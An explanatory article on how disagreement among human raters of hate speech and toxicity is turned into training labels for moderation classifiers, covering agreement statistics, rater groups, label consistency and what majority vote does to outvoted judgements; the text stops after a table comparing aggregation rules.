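# Annotator disagreement and minority views in training labels for content moderation classifiers

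## How crowd judgements become training labels

Content moderation is the screening of online posts against a platform's rules. On large platforms, much of this work is done by classifiers, machine-learning models that estimate how likely a post is to be hate speech, harassment or other harmful text. A classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled. Developers usually ask several people to label each example, and those people often disagree. In HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts, three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that the three disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts.

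When annotators disagree about a post, most developers reduce their votes to a single label before training. Some of the discarded votes are mistakes by annotators who misread the post or clicked the wrong button. Others are considered judgements by annotators who interpreted the post differently and may have known more about it than the rest, but a table of votes doesn't distinguish these from the mistakes.

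### From a post to a score to an action

The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A website sends it a comment and gets back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to drive someone out of the discussion. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9.

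The score affects moderation only after somebody picks a threshold and decides what happens to posts on either side of it. Talk, the commenting software that Coral makes for news sites, came with a default toxicity threshold of 0.8, which each newsroom could change. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes two common arrangements. For posts that users have reported, the platform removes those that score above the threshold and sends the rest to human moderators. For new posts, which are far more numerous, moderators skip those the model rates as safe enough and review the rest.

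Lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging posts catches more hate but also more harmless speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested Perspective and several open models on tweets in eight languages. No threshold gave both high precision (most flagged tweets are hateful) and high recall (most hateful tweets are flagged). But about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so human reviewers can find much of the hate by reviewing the highest-scoring tweets first.

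Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that a toxicity score matches neither the severity of a comment nor the level of agreement among the people who labelled such comments, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten people would call the comment toxic. The usual repair is calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities until they match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of comments with a score of 0.9 are labelled toxic. Those frequencies still come from human labels, so calibrated scores depend on how the labelling process handled disagreement.

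Training works on pairs of a text and a label. The model assigns a probability to each possible label, a loss function measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. For a single recorded label, the standard loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that label. If the recorded label is "hateful", the loss is 0.51 when the model gives that label a probability of 0.6, and 0.11 when it gives 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty about the recorded label, even where one of the three raters rejected it. Some platforms now skip this step and write their policy directly into a language model's prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and adds that checking such a system often still means comparing it with human labels.

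### The labelling pipeline

Hateful posts are rare, so developers first have to find enough of them to label. In Tonneau and colleagues' sample, which represents a full day on Twitter in September 2022, 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across languages, so 10,000 random tweets would yield about 29 examples. Most projects therefore look where such posts are more common. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 73 used keyword searches. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier by mixing random samples with texts that an earlier model scored either high or close to 0.5. This turned up as many as 22 times more harmful examples. Both methods probably also increase disagreement, since a search for slurs also returns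 posts by people who use them about themselves, and texts scored near 0.5 are likely to divide human readers.

The next step is to write the guidelines. Tonneau and colleagues followed Twitter's policy at the time and defined hate as an attack on a protected group or incitement against it, offensive content as abuse without such a target, and everything else as neutral. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found that vague instructions make annotators rely on their own judgement, so the team held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

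Then the project recruits raters. A rater is a person who labels content for training or testing a classifier (papers also use annotator, labeller or crowd worker), and the rater pool is the group from which a project draws the raters for each item. Pools range widely in size. Tonneau and colleagues trained 36 native speakers, three for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, while Jigsaw published a dataset with labels from almost 9,000 people, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 78 of the 135 datasets included no demographic information about their raters, so there is no way to find out whose judgements the final labels don't reflect.

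Each item then goes to several raters, three in the Twitter study and between three and ten for most comments in Jigsaw's dataset. An item's label distribution is the share of its raters who chose each label. If two of three choose "hateful", the distribution is 0.67 to 0.33. With so few raters, the distribution is a very coarse estimate of how a larger crowd would label the item.

Projects also try to catch raters who are not paying attention. Tonneau and colleagues hid four clear-cut examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if a rater missed them. Other projects calculate a reliability score, which uses a rater's labels to estimate how trustworthy the rater is. A planted example with an obvious answer tests attention, but a score based on agreement with other raters can also fall when someone reads carefully and disagrees with them. Confidence filters assess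 individual labels rather than raters, and drop, correct or down-weight labels to which a trained model gives low probability. Some filters use an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions developers combine or compare.

Wang and colleagues found 48 datasets that combined the remaining votes by simple majority, 27 that brought in extra raters, eight that held meetings and nine that discarded disputed items. The choice of method can decide the label. Suppose two raters see a post and only one calls it hateful. *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of Mexican Spanish videos, uses the more severe label, so the post would count as hateful. *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of AI-generated images, has a third rater decide. The nine datasets that discarded disputed items would have left the post out. Tonneau and colleagues used the majority vote of three raters, but their first author also reviewed every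 tweet that at least one rater had marked as hateful.

Developers usually train the model on the single label left after aggregation. They can also train on the distribution of labels, called a soft label, or build a per-rater model that predicts how each rater would label an item. For testing, they hold back some labelled items and compare the model's predictions with the recorded labels. Those test labels normally come from the same pipeline, so a prediction that matches the one dissenting rater is counted as wrong, whether or not the dissenter was right.

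### Outvoted labels and minority-group raters

When most of an item's raters choose the same label, that label is the majority label, and any other label a rater gives for that item is an outvoted label. A minority-group rater is a person who belongs to a social group that is small in the rater pool, whether or not their labels are outvoted.

Suppose one rater in ten in a pool is gay, and five raters label a comment that gay men are welcome at the club as long as they keep away from the youth teams. Four straight raters see a clumsy remark and choose "not hateful". The fifth rater, who is gay, recognises an old accusation and chooses "hateful". The outvoted label comes from a minority-group rater who also belongs to the target group, the people the comment is about. Suppose the same raters then label a comment that calls gay people vermin. The gay rater and three others choose "hateful",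 but a straight rater at the end of a long shift clicks "not hateful" by mistake. This label is also outvoted, but removing it loses no minority view and improves the data.

The first pattern also appears in survey data. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. This is a difference between averages, so it does not establish why any particular rater dissented.

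### Measuring agreement

Projects report how far their raters agree, and the raw percentage flatters them when the harmful label is rare. Two raters who both answered "not hateful" to everything would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as usual. The table shows it for two invented sets of 100 comments.

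| | Hate is rare | Hate is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say hateful | 4 | 47 |
| Both say not hateful | 90 | 47 |
| Only the first says hateful | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second says hateful | 3 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.88 |

In the left column, each rater labels 7% of the comments hateful, so chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or 0.87. The raters disagree on six comments in each column, but in the left column those six are among only ten that at least one rater labelled hateful.

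Krippendorff's alpha instead divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs among all raters together, and subtracts the result from 1. For the left column this is 1 − 0.06/0.131, again 0.54. Alpha handles any number of raters, which is why *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) uses kappa for pairs of raters and alpha for all three together. Alpha can also count some disagreements as smaller than others. For example, *Explain the Flag* (2026) places a middle label halfway between "no" and "yes". Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, also extends the chance correction to groups of raters.

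The gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement is just as wide in real data. The two initial raters in *AnimalFarm* agreed on 96.0% of images, but their alpha was 0.562. Tonneau and colleagues' raters agreed more than 97% of the time when marking scams, but their kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages.

*SEAHateCheck* (2026) cites 0.667 as a commonly accepted minimum for alpha and notes that hate speech tasks tend to fall below it. A lower value shows that these raters, with these instructions and this mix of content, did not label interchangeably. The cause could be careless raters, a badly written rule, or posts on which thoughtful people differ, and alpha cannot distinguish between them. A high value can also mislead, because alpha hardly changes if one rater in twenty dissents on every post about her own group and such posts are few.

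### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

The meaning of a disagreement between raters depends on their task. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of labelling. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply a written rule and set aside their own views, so a departure from the rule is an error. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own judgement, and the differences between them are part of the data, much as in an opinion survey.

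Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every rater the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group.

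Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but a short definition removed none. The effect was large partly because of the choice of posts. All 200 had split an earlier set of raters two to one, so there was a lot of disagreement for guidelines to resolve. Still, carelessness is unlikely to explain the low agreement figures, because the groups came from the same crowdwork site and similar people agreed well once they had a full rule to apply. Their agreement does not show that the rule was good, since the prescriptive group was told to disregard its own feelings.

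Platforms have reason to prefer prescriptive labels, because they must enforce one policy on everybody, and users can read and dispute a written rule. But Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the process of writing the rule can disregard non-majority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. No rule covers every post, so raters must use their own judgement on the rest. In a study by Tonneau and colleagues, trained raters applying Twitter's policy reached a kappa of 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. These values are not directly comparable with the 0.78, because the study used three labels and its sample contained very little hate.

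For example, three raters might be asked whether the comment "Proud to march with my fellow queers today" is hateful. "Queer" is a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that members of the insulted group now use for themselves. Two raters see the slur and choose "hateful", while the third, who is queer, chooses "not hateful".

Suppose the task was prescriptive and used Twitter's rule, which required an attack on a protected group or incitement against it. The comment contains neither, so the outvoted rater applied the rule correctly, and a majority vote would put the other two raters' error into the training data. The project should correct the label and add a line on reclaimed slurs to the guidelines. If the policy had instead banned the word no matter who used it, the outvoted rater would have been wrong.

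If the question was instead whether the raters personally found the comment hateful, and all three read it attentively, nobody made an error. The 0.67 to 0.33 split tells us a little about how this pool reads the comment, and a pool with more queer raters might well have split the other way. Changing any of the three answers would falsify the survey. However, the votes alone cannot rule out a mistake, because a two-to-one split could also come from one rater misreading the post, as Muhumuza and colleagues point out.

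Many datasets don't state whether raters were meant to apply a rule or give their own opinion. Röttger and colleagues could not place a 2017 hate speech dataset by Davidson and colleagues in either category, because it gave raters a brief definition but also asked them to judge such things as the writer's intent. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Jigsaw's Perspective over-moderated reclaimed slurs, but Jigsaw did not document who its raters were or how they labelled the data, so outsiders cannot establish whether the raters were misapplying a rule or giving their own opinion.

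## Why raters disagree

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort the causes of rater disagreement into three groups. Data factors lie in the text, which may be ambiguous or missing context. Task factors lie in the instructions, the rating scale and the working conditions. Annotator factors include a rater's social groups, personal values and errors.

Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic from random variation. Systematic variation follows a pattern that a model can learn. For example, a rater who objects to every slur will probably object to the next one. Random variation, such as a slip of the mouse, has no such pattern. Both kinds can reflect either opinion or error. A rater who doesn't know that one anti-gay slur is also British slang for a cigarette will make a systematic error, mislabeling post after post about smoking. A careful rater who is torn over a borderline joke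 may label it differently on different days.

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey about online toxicity, divides disagreement into reducible and irreducible kinds. Reducible disagreement shrinks as raters get missing context, relevant expertise or more time. Irreducible disagreement remains because raters have different beliefs about what is toxic. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because no project can give its raters everything they lack. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" for plausible differences between labels, because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid.

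### From carelessness to experience

Crowd workers usually earn a fixed sum per task, which gives them a reason to hurry. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023), 109 workers each labeled 30 tweets for sexist hate speech and spent about 15 seconds on a tweet. These figures exclude nine others who failed an attention check. Spam detection is designed to catch workers who click without reading, but careful workers also make mistakes when they are tired.

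Other disagreements come from the text itself. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, describes a tweet saying that some women badly want "a lemonade moment". One reader took it as a reference to Beyoncé, another thought it was nonsense, and they chose opposite labels for how the tweet used a slur. Another post paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname without mentioning the song. A rater who didn't recognise the lyrics had no way to tell that the words were borrowed.

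When instructions are vague, raters have to use their own definitions. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine crowd workers, one of whom said he would follow a task's definition of hate speech if it gave one and otherwise use his own. Another followed the requester's rules even when she disagreed with them. A third avoided subjective answers because some requesters refuse to pay for them. Agreement among paid raters can therefore come partly from workers guessing what the requester wants, and some considered dissent is never recorded.

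Raters who understand a post the same way can still set different thresholds for harm. One interviewee had learned from earlier tasks to expect true hate speech to contain a call to violence, or at least something worse than political incorrectness. Another leaned towards labelling a tweet hateful whenever it might make somebody uncomfortable. These two would probably disagree about an insult with no threat in it, however long they considered it. Social groups also differ in how much content they want platforms to remove.

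Finally, raters disagree because some know things that others don't. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Zhang and colleagues point out that some crowd workers outside the United States pose as Americans to get better-paid tasks and then misunderstand local terms. These workers add errors to the labels and falsify the record of who the raters were.

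Several of these causes can affect the same label. A post is ambiguous only to people who lack the knowledge to interpret it, and a better guideline may settle a case that two raters would otherwise decide by their own thresholds.

### Insiders and outsiders

Measuring how membership of the target group affects labels requires members and non-members to label the same posts. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected such labels on content about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. They started with 2,520 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written text about minorities. For each statement, they had a language model write a preceding comment and a reply, in one harmful and one benign version. After they removed the poor ones, these added 4,302 posts, for a total of 6,822.

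The team recruited 828 raters in the United States. For each post, three members of the target group (insiders) and three non-members (outsiders) rated how toxic the post would be to that group, on a scale from 1 to 5. An insider does not always belong to a minority group. Women, for example, are the insiders for a comment about women, but they can make up half of the rater pool.

Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when outsiders overlook content that insiders find toxic, and "amplified harm" when outsiders see toxicity in content that insiders consider benign. Amplified harm was more common overall. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to content about Asians. For content about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement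 were closer to balanced.

Chance accounts for part of the 27.5%, because any two panels of three will sometimes disagree. Suppose 70% of all people, insiders and outsiders alike, would call a certain post toxic. A panel of three then has a toxic majority 78% of the time, and two such panels reach different verdicts about a third of the time. But chance would produce missed and amplified harm equally often, so it doesn't explain why the errors lean one way for Asians and the other way for LGBTQ+ people. The wording of the question may explain some of the lean. Raters were asked how toxic a post would be to the target group, so outsiders had to guess how other people would react, and they may have been quicker to call a post toxic when they thought of the group as vulnerable.

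Given these results, a classifier trained mostly on outsiders' labels would learn to leave up some posts about Asians that Asian raters find toxic. It would also learn to remove some posts about LGBTQ+ people that LGBTQ+ raters find harmless, possibly including posts by LGBTQ+ people. Lowering the removal threshold for every post would reduce the first problem but make the second worse. A developer who discounts a minority's judgements can't tell which error will result without knowing what the content is about.

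Suvarna and colleagues also tested existing toxicity detectors against the insiders' labels and found an average accuracy of 63.6%. This is poor, because about 40% of the posts in the dataset count as toxic, and a detector that labeled every post non-toxic would score around 60%. The posts are machine-written, though, so accuracy may differ on posts by real users.

### Disagreement within a community

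If insiders agreed with each other, a project could send each post to members of its target group and use their answer. Chance and colleagues tested whether insiders agree about three slurs that some of their targets have reclaimed: the n-word, the b-word, and an anti-gay slur that the paper calls the f-word. They recruited 21 raters through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three organisations for researchers. Each rater labelled 100 texts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed, with six to nine raters per slur. Raters judged whether the use was derogatory and whether a moderation model should report the text as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the community and then that the author didn't.

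The study also compared these answers with scores from Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer. For each text, the researchers measured the distance between the share of raters who wanted it reported and Perspective's score for attacks on identity. The last two rows of the table show the average distance, where 0 is a perfect match.

| | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha: is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
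| Alpha: report it, if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Alpha: report it, if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Distance from Perspective, insider author | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Distance from Perspective, outsider author | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Alpha never exceeds 0.33, about half the commonly accepted minimum of 0.667. Interviewees gave some of the reasons. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word and regarded it as the language of cisgender gay men, although the study had assigned it to LGBTQ+ raters as a whole. Others had grown up outside the United States, in places where the same words had a different history.

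For texts with the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to what raters wanted when the raters imagined an author who wasn't Black (a distance of 0.14) than when they imagined a Black author (0.42). Each text has the same score in both rows, so the difference comes from the raters' answers. No text with the n-word scored below 0.40, even when most raters wouldn't have reported a Black author for it. A score isn't meant to equal the share of people who would report a text, so the distances don't measure how many decisions were wrong. The difference is almost absent for the f-word and slightly reversed for the b-word.

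With so few raters, all from research networks, the study can't establish what Black, LGBTQ+ or female users think in general, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that it does. It does show that even when a project recruits only members of a community, they can disagree, and a majority vote would then discard some members' labels in favour of others'.

### Why demographics say little about one rater

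A real gap between two groups' average ratings may still predict individual ratings poorly. If 60% of insiders and 40% of outsiders call a comment toxic, guessing "toxic" for every insider and "not toxic" for every outsider will be wrong for four people in ten. Inferring a person's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing a rater's groups improves predictions of that rater's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American raters and started from a model that had learned from each rater's own earlier labels. They then added components shared by all raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly assigned raters to groups of the same sizes. On a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to toxic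 and non-toxic labels, the original model scored 68.0 for men, the model with real gender groups 67.7 and the model with random groups 67.6. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4, in the same order. No differences were statistically significant for any attribute.

The groups may have added little because the model had already learned each rater's habits. A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), partly addresses this objection. It trained a language model on 147,297 ratings of offensiveness, safety, politeness, intimacy and sentiment, then tested it on raters who were not in the training data. For these raters, adding age, gender, race and education gave negligible gains over the text alone. The attributes did help with raters seen in training, but mainly with those whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so that the profile identified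 the individual rater.

Some earlier reports of demographic effects may also rest on regressions that ignore who gave which label. Such a regression treats 50 labels from one strict woman as 50 separate pieces of evidence about women. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, avoided this by giving every rater and every comment a separate baseline. In two of their datasets, one on offensiveness with 262 raters and one on hate speech with 1,385, no rater characteristic had a clear effect of its own. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) also reports no significant influence of gender once its model allowed for differences between tweets and between raters.

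Raters' characteristics mattered more in combination with particular texts than on their own. In the offensiveness data, older raters gave higher scores to comments with more hateful words, but the number of hateful words made little difference to younger raters' scores. An average over all comments would hide most of this difference. Maurer and colleagues used a method that pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so their result doesn't rule out weak effects of age, gender or race across all texts.

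Attitudes may be more informative than demographics. In the study of sexist tweets by Hettiachchi and colleagues, left-leaning workers agreed with the expert labels on 70.3% of tweets in a simple hateful-or-not task, compared with 57.5% for centrists and 62.6% for right-leaning workers. Men and women didn't differ significantly in how often they agreed with the experts. Left-leaning workers labeled 28.9% of tweets hateful, compared with 41.5% for right-leaning workers. The experts were three of the study's authors, so the agreement rates, which are reported as accuracy, also measure how much a worker thinks like them.

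Women in that study called more tweets hateful than men did (42.4% against 31.4%), but in ModelCitizens outsiders gave higher ratings to content about women. The pattern may have reversed because the tweets mentioned real women in public life, while the ModelCitizens statements were machine-generated. When workers in the tweet study had to choose between defined types of hate speech, men and women no longer differed significantly.

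These findings don't refute the group differences in ModelCitizens. Suvarna and colleagues matched raters with content about their own groups, where Orlikowski and colleagues expected group membership to matter most, while the prediction studies mostly used general comments. A project that wants insiders' judgements has good reason to recruit insiders, but it can't safely assume that a gay rater's outvoted label expresses what gay people think, or that a straight rater's is a mistake.

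### What a two-to-one split can mean

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, and again at least two weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check chose the same label both times in 74.5% of cases, with individual rates ranging from 20% to 91.6%. Half of the texts were in the other language the second time, but this didn't lower agreement. The majority label was more stable and stayed the same for 88.4% of texts.

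In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues studied 16 American raters and 50 texts that had divided earlier raters. When judging offensiveness, people agreed with their own earlier label 74.4% of the time and with another person's label 68.3% of the time. So on difficult texts, much of the apparent disagreement between people also occurs when one person labels the same text twice.

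Raters who label inconsistently can split a vote even when they hold the same view. Suppose every rater has a settled view of each post but gives the opposite label 15% of the time, at random. Two labels from the same rater then match with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, which is the figure from the hate speech experiment. If three raters share the same view of a post, their labels are unanimous with probability 0.85³ + 0.15³, or about 0.62, so they split two to one about 38% of the time.

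If one of the three holds a different view, the chance of a split rises to 87%. If the three raters share a view on 70 of 100 posts and one of them differs on the other 30, about 27 of the 70 and 26 of the 30 will split two to one. In about 18 of those 26 splits, the lone label comes from the rater who sees the post differently. In the other 8, somebody's slip has put another rater in the minority. All 53 splits look the same in the table of votes, but only about a third of the outvoted labels are dissenting views that a project might want to keep.

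The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. Raters slip less often on clear-cut posts, and some people who change their label have changed their mind. With a lower error rate, fewer of the lone labels would be accidents, but some still would be. Without further information, a developer can't remove all the accidents from the training data without also deleting some considered judgements.

### Telling a mistake from a view

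The simplest way to learn more about an outvoted label is to have the same person label the post again. In the model above, a slip would recur 15% of the time and a settled view 85% of the time, so an outvoted rater who gives the same label two weeks later probably didn't click it by accident. The interval matters because people who see a post again in the same session may answer from memory. Few projects do this. *Consistency is Key* searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves.

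A rater who gives an item the same label twice may still be wrong, since someone who misunderstands a word will misunderstand it again. A changed label doesn't prove carelessness either. Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to identify the cause of disagreement by looking at both raters' consistency over time and their agreement with one another. Items on which raters were consistent but disagreed with one another would be subjective, and items on which they were neither consistent nor in agreement would be ambiguous or poorly labelled. To check this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. They barely agreed on the offensive language items (a kappa of 0.26), and the experiment showed no significant link between their categories and the raters' behaviour.

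Asking raters for their reasons can help distinguish errors from legitimate variation. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues define an error as a label assigned for an invalid reason, and legitimate variation as different labels with valid reasons. They studied natural language inference, where people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four raters labelled 500 items and wrote 1,933 explanations. In a second round, the raters judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. The researchers found many errors among labels that had looked like ordinary variation.

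A rater who rereads their own explanation and withdraws it has almost certainly found a mistake. Rejection by other raters is weaker evidence of a mistake. Of 153 "neither" labels that failed the check, 92 failed only because the other raters jointly rejected them. In content moderation, such a rejection could just repeat the original majority vote. If a gay rater explains that a comment repeats an old accusation against gay men, three raters who have never heard of the accusation may call the explanation invalid.

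Raters' explanations can also reveal disagreement when their labels match. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that in about 13% of items, people who chose the same label had understood the text differently. Full explanations are expensive to collect, and cheaper substitutes such as highlighting lose information. In HateXplain, raters who chose different labels often highlighted the same words.

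In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked crowd workers to mark a range of acceptable toxicity ratings for each comment instead of a single point. A wide range means that the rater is unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. Adding context tests whether the rater lacked information. Raters disagree when their ranges overlap less than expected given their widths. On a scale from 0 to 1, two raters who mark 0.1–0.2 and 0.7–0.8 are both confident and disagree. Two who mark 0.2–0.8 and 0.3–0.9 are unsure but compatible, although they could have appeared to disagree if each had to pick one number.

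The experiment used 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with 25 new workers for each condition. For the most ambiguous tenth of the comments, only five in all, showing workers the comment being replied to reduced ambiguity by 25.7%. Extreme scores tend to fall when measured again, but the same comments showed no significant drop when workers got extra guidelines instead of context. Across all 50 comments, context raised disagreement by 3.5%, which was not significant by the study's own standard. Raters who understand a comment better may find that they object to different things in it.

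Added context also had mixed effects in ModelCitizens. It brought raters inside and outside the targeted group closer together on content about Asian and Black people, but moved them further apart on content about the other six groups. If an outvoted rater joins the majority after seeing the full thread, the earlier label came from missing information and may have been a sensible reading of the comment alone. If the majority instead switches to the outvoted rater's label, that rater had probably guessed the context correctly. If they still disagree after seeing the context, the disagreement has some other cause, such as different thresholds for labeling a comment harmful.

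Discussion can reveal the thresholds raters use. Chen and Zhang put two or three workers in a chat room to compare their ratings and write a guideline for similar cases. Other workers then rated the comments using these guidelines, and disagreement on the most disputed tenth of comments fell by 11.2%. The guidelines had no significant effect when applied to all the comments.

Under one of these rules, statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. This settles a real ambiguity in the task, but it also favors one view. A demand that a country stop admitting Muslims is a statement about policy, so a Muslim rater who had called it toxic would now be counted as wrong. As in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, agreement under a rule doesn't show that the rule is right. Discussion gives better evidence about a particular label when the outvoted rater points out a word or reference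 that someone misread. Projects that use discussion should therefore keep the labels from before it, along with each rater's stated reason for changing or keeping their label.

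## What majority vote does to outvoted judgements

Few projects ask raters to label a post again or explain their choice. Most use the votes they have, usually by recording the label that got the most.

Suppose 20% of a rater pool would flag a certain comment as toxic and the other 80% would not. A project draws n raters at random, where n is odd, and records the majority label. The probability that this label is "toxic" is

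P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(n−k), summed from k = (n+1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. With three raters, either two of them flag the comment (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three do (0.2³ = 0.008), which makes 10.4%. With five raters the probability is 5.8%, and with eleven it is 1.2%.

Majority vote gives the same result whatever the reason for the 20%. Suppose everyone in the pool finds the comment harmless but clicks the wrong button one time in five. Then 10.4% is an error rate, and using eleven raters instead of three makes errors nine times rarer. Now suppose nobody misclicks, and a fifth of the pool has read the comment carefully and considers it toxic. Using eleven raters then makes their judgement nine times less likely to decide the label. The chance that at least one rater flags the comment rises from 49% to 91%, but with eleven raters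 the dissenting view is nearly always outvoted.

More votes can also make a wrong label more likely. If a written policy bans a comment but only a fifth of raters know enough to see why, the majority label is wrong 89.6% of the time with three raters and 98.8% with eleven. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured this effect by having a language model vote repeatedly on whether coding work met set criteria. With seven votes, accuracy was 99.6% in cases where a single vote was usually right, but it fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% in cases where a single vote was usually wrong.

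Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical argument for voting, requires voters who are right more often than not. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) extends the theorem to rare labels. For each label, the pool needs enough raters who recognise it to outweigh those who tend to get it wrong, so a pool that is good at recognising harmless comments can still fail to recognise one kind of hate.

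### Who gets outvoted

The 20% in the example need not belong to any one social group. When a group is small in the pool, often none of its members rate a given comment, so a better counting rule has no outvoted label to recover. If the group makes up a tenth of the pool, 73% of three-rater panels include none of its members, and they are the majority on only 2.8%. *NUTMEG* (2025), which simulated groups of different sizes, notes the same problem when each item has few raters.

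In a toxicity dataset described in *Venire* (2024), each comment had five ratings. Of the individual ratings, 29% were "toxic", but only 21% of comments had a toxic majority. For every 100 ratings, the majority vote therefore overruled eight more "toxic" labels than "not toxic" labels.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared raters' own labels with the majority labels across eight tasks. When judging whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. In a separate dataset on sentiment, kappa averaged 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters. The difference was statistically significant, but scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.26, so many Black raters agreed with the majority more than many White raters did. Agreement did not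 differ significantly between men and women or between political groups.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". The sentiment figures support a weaker claim, that majority labels match some groups' judgements slightly less closely than others', on average. A group's size in the annotator pool also matters, whatever its position in society. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different groups judge safety and found the closest match to majority labels among women, white people, graduates and Generation Z, each of which was the majority group in its category.

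### Other simple rules

A project can replace the majority vote with another rule. The table applies four rules to the comment that 20% of the pool would flag.

| Outcome | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: "toxic" | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Any flag counts: "toxic" | 48.8% | 67.2% | 91.4% |
| Discard contested items: comment lost | 48.0% | 67.2% | 91.4% |
| Expert decides contested items: "toxic" | 10.4% | 13.5% | 18.3% |

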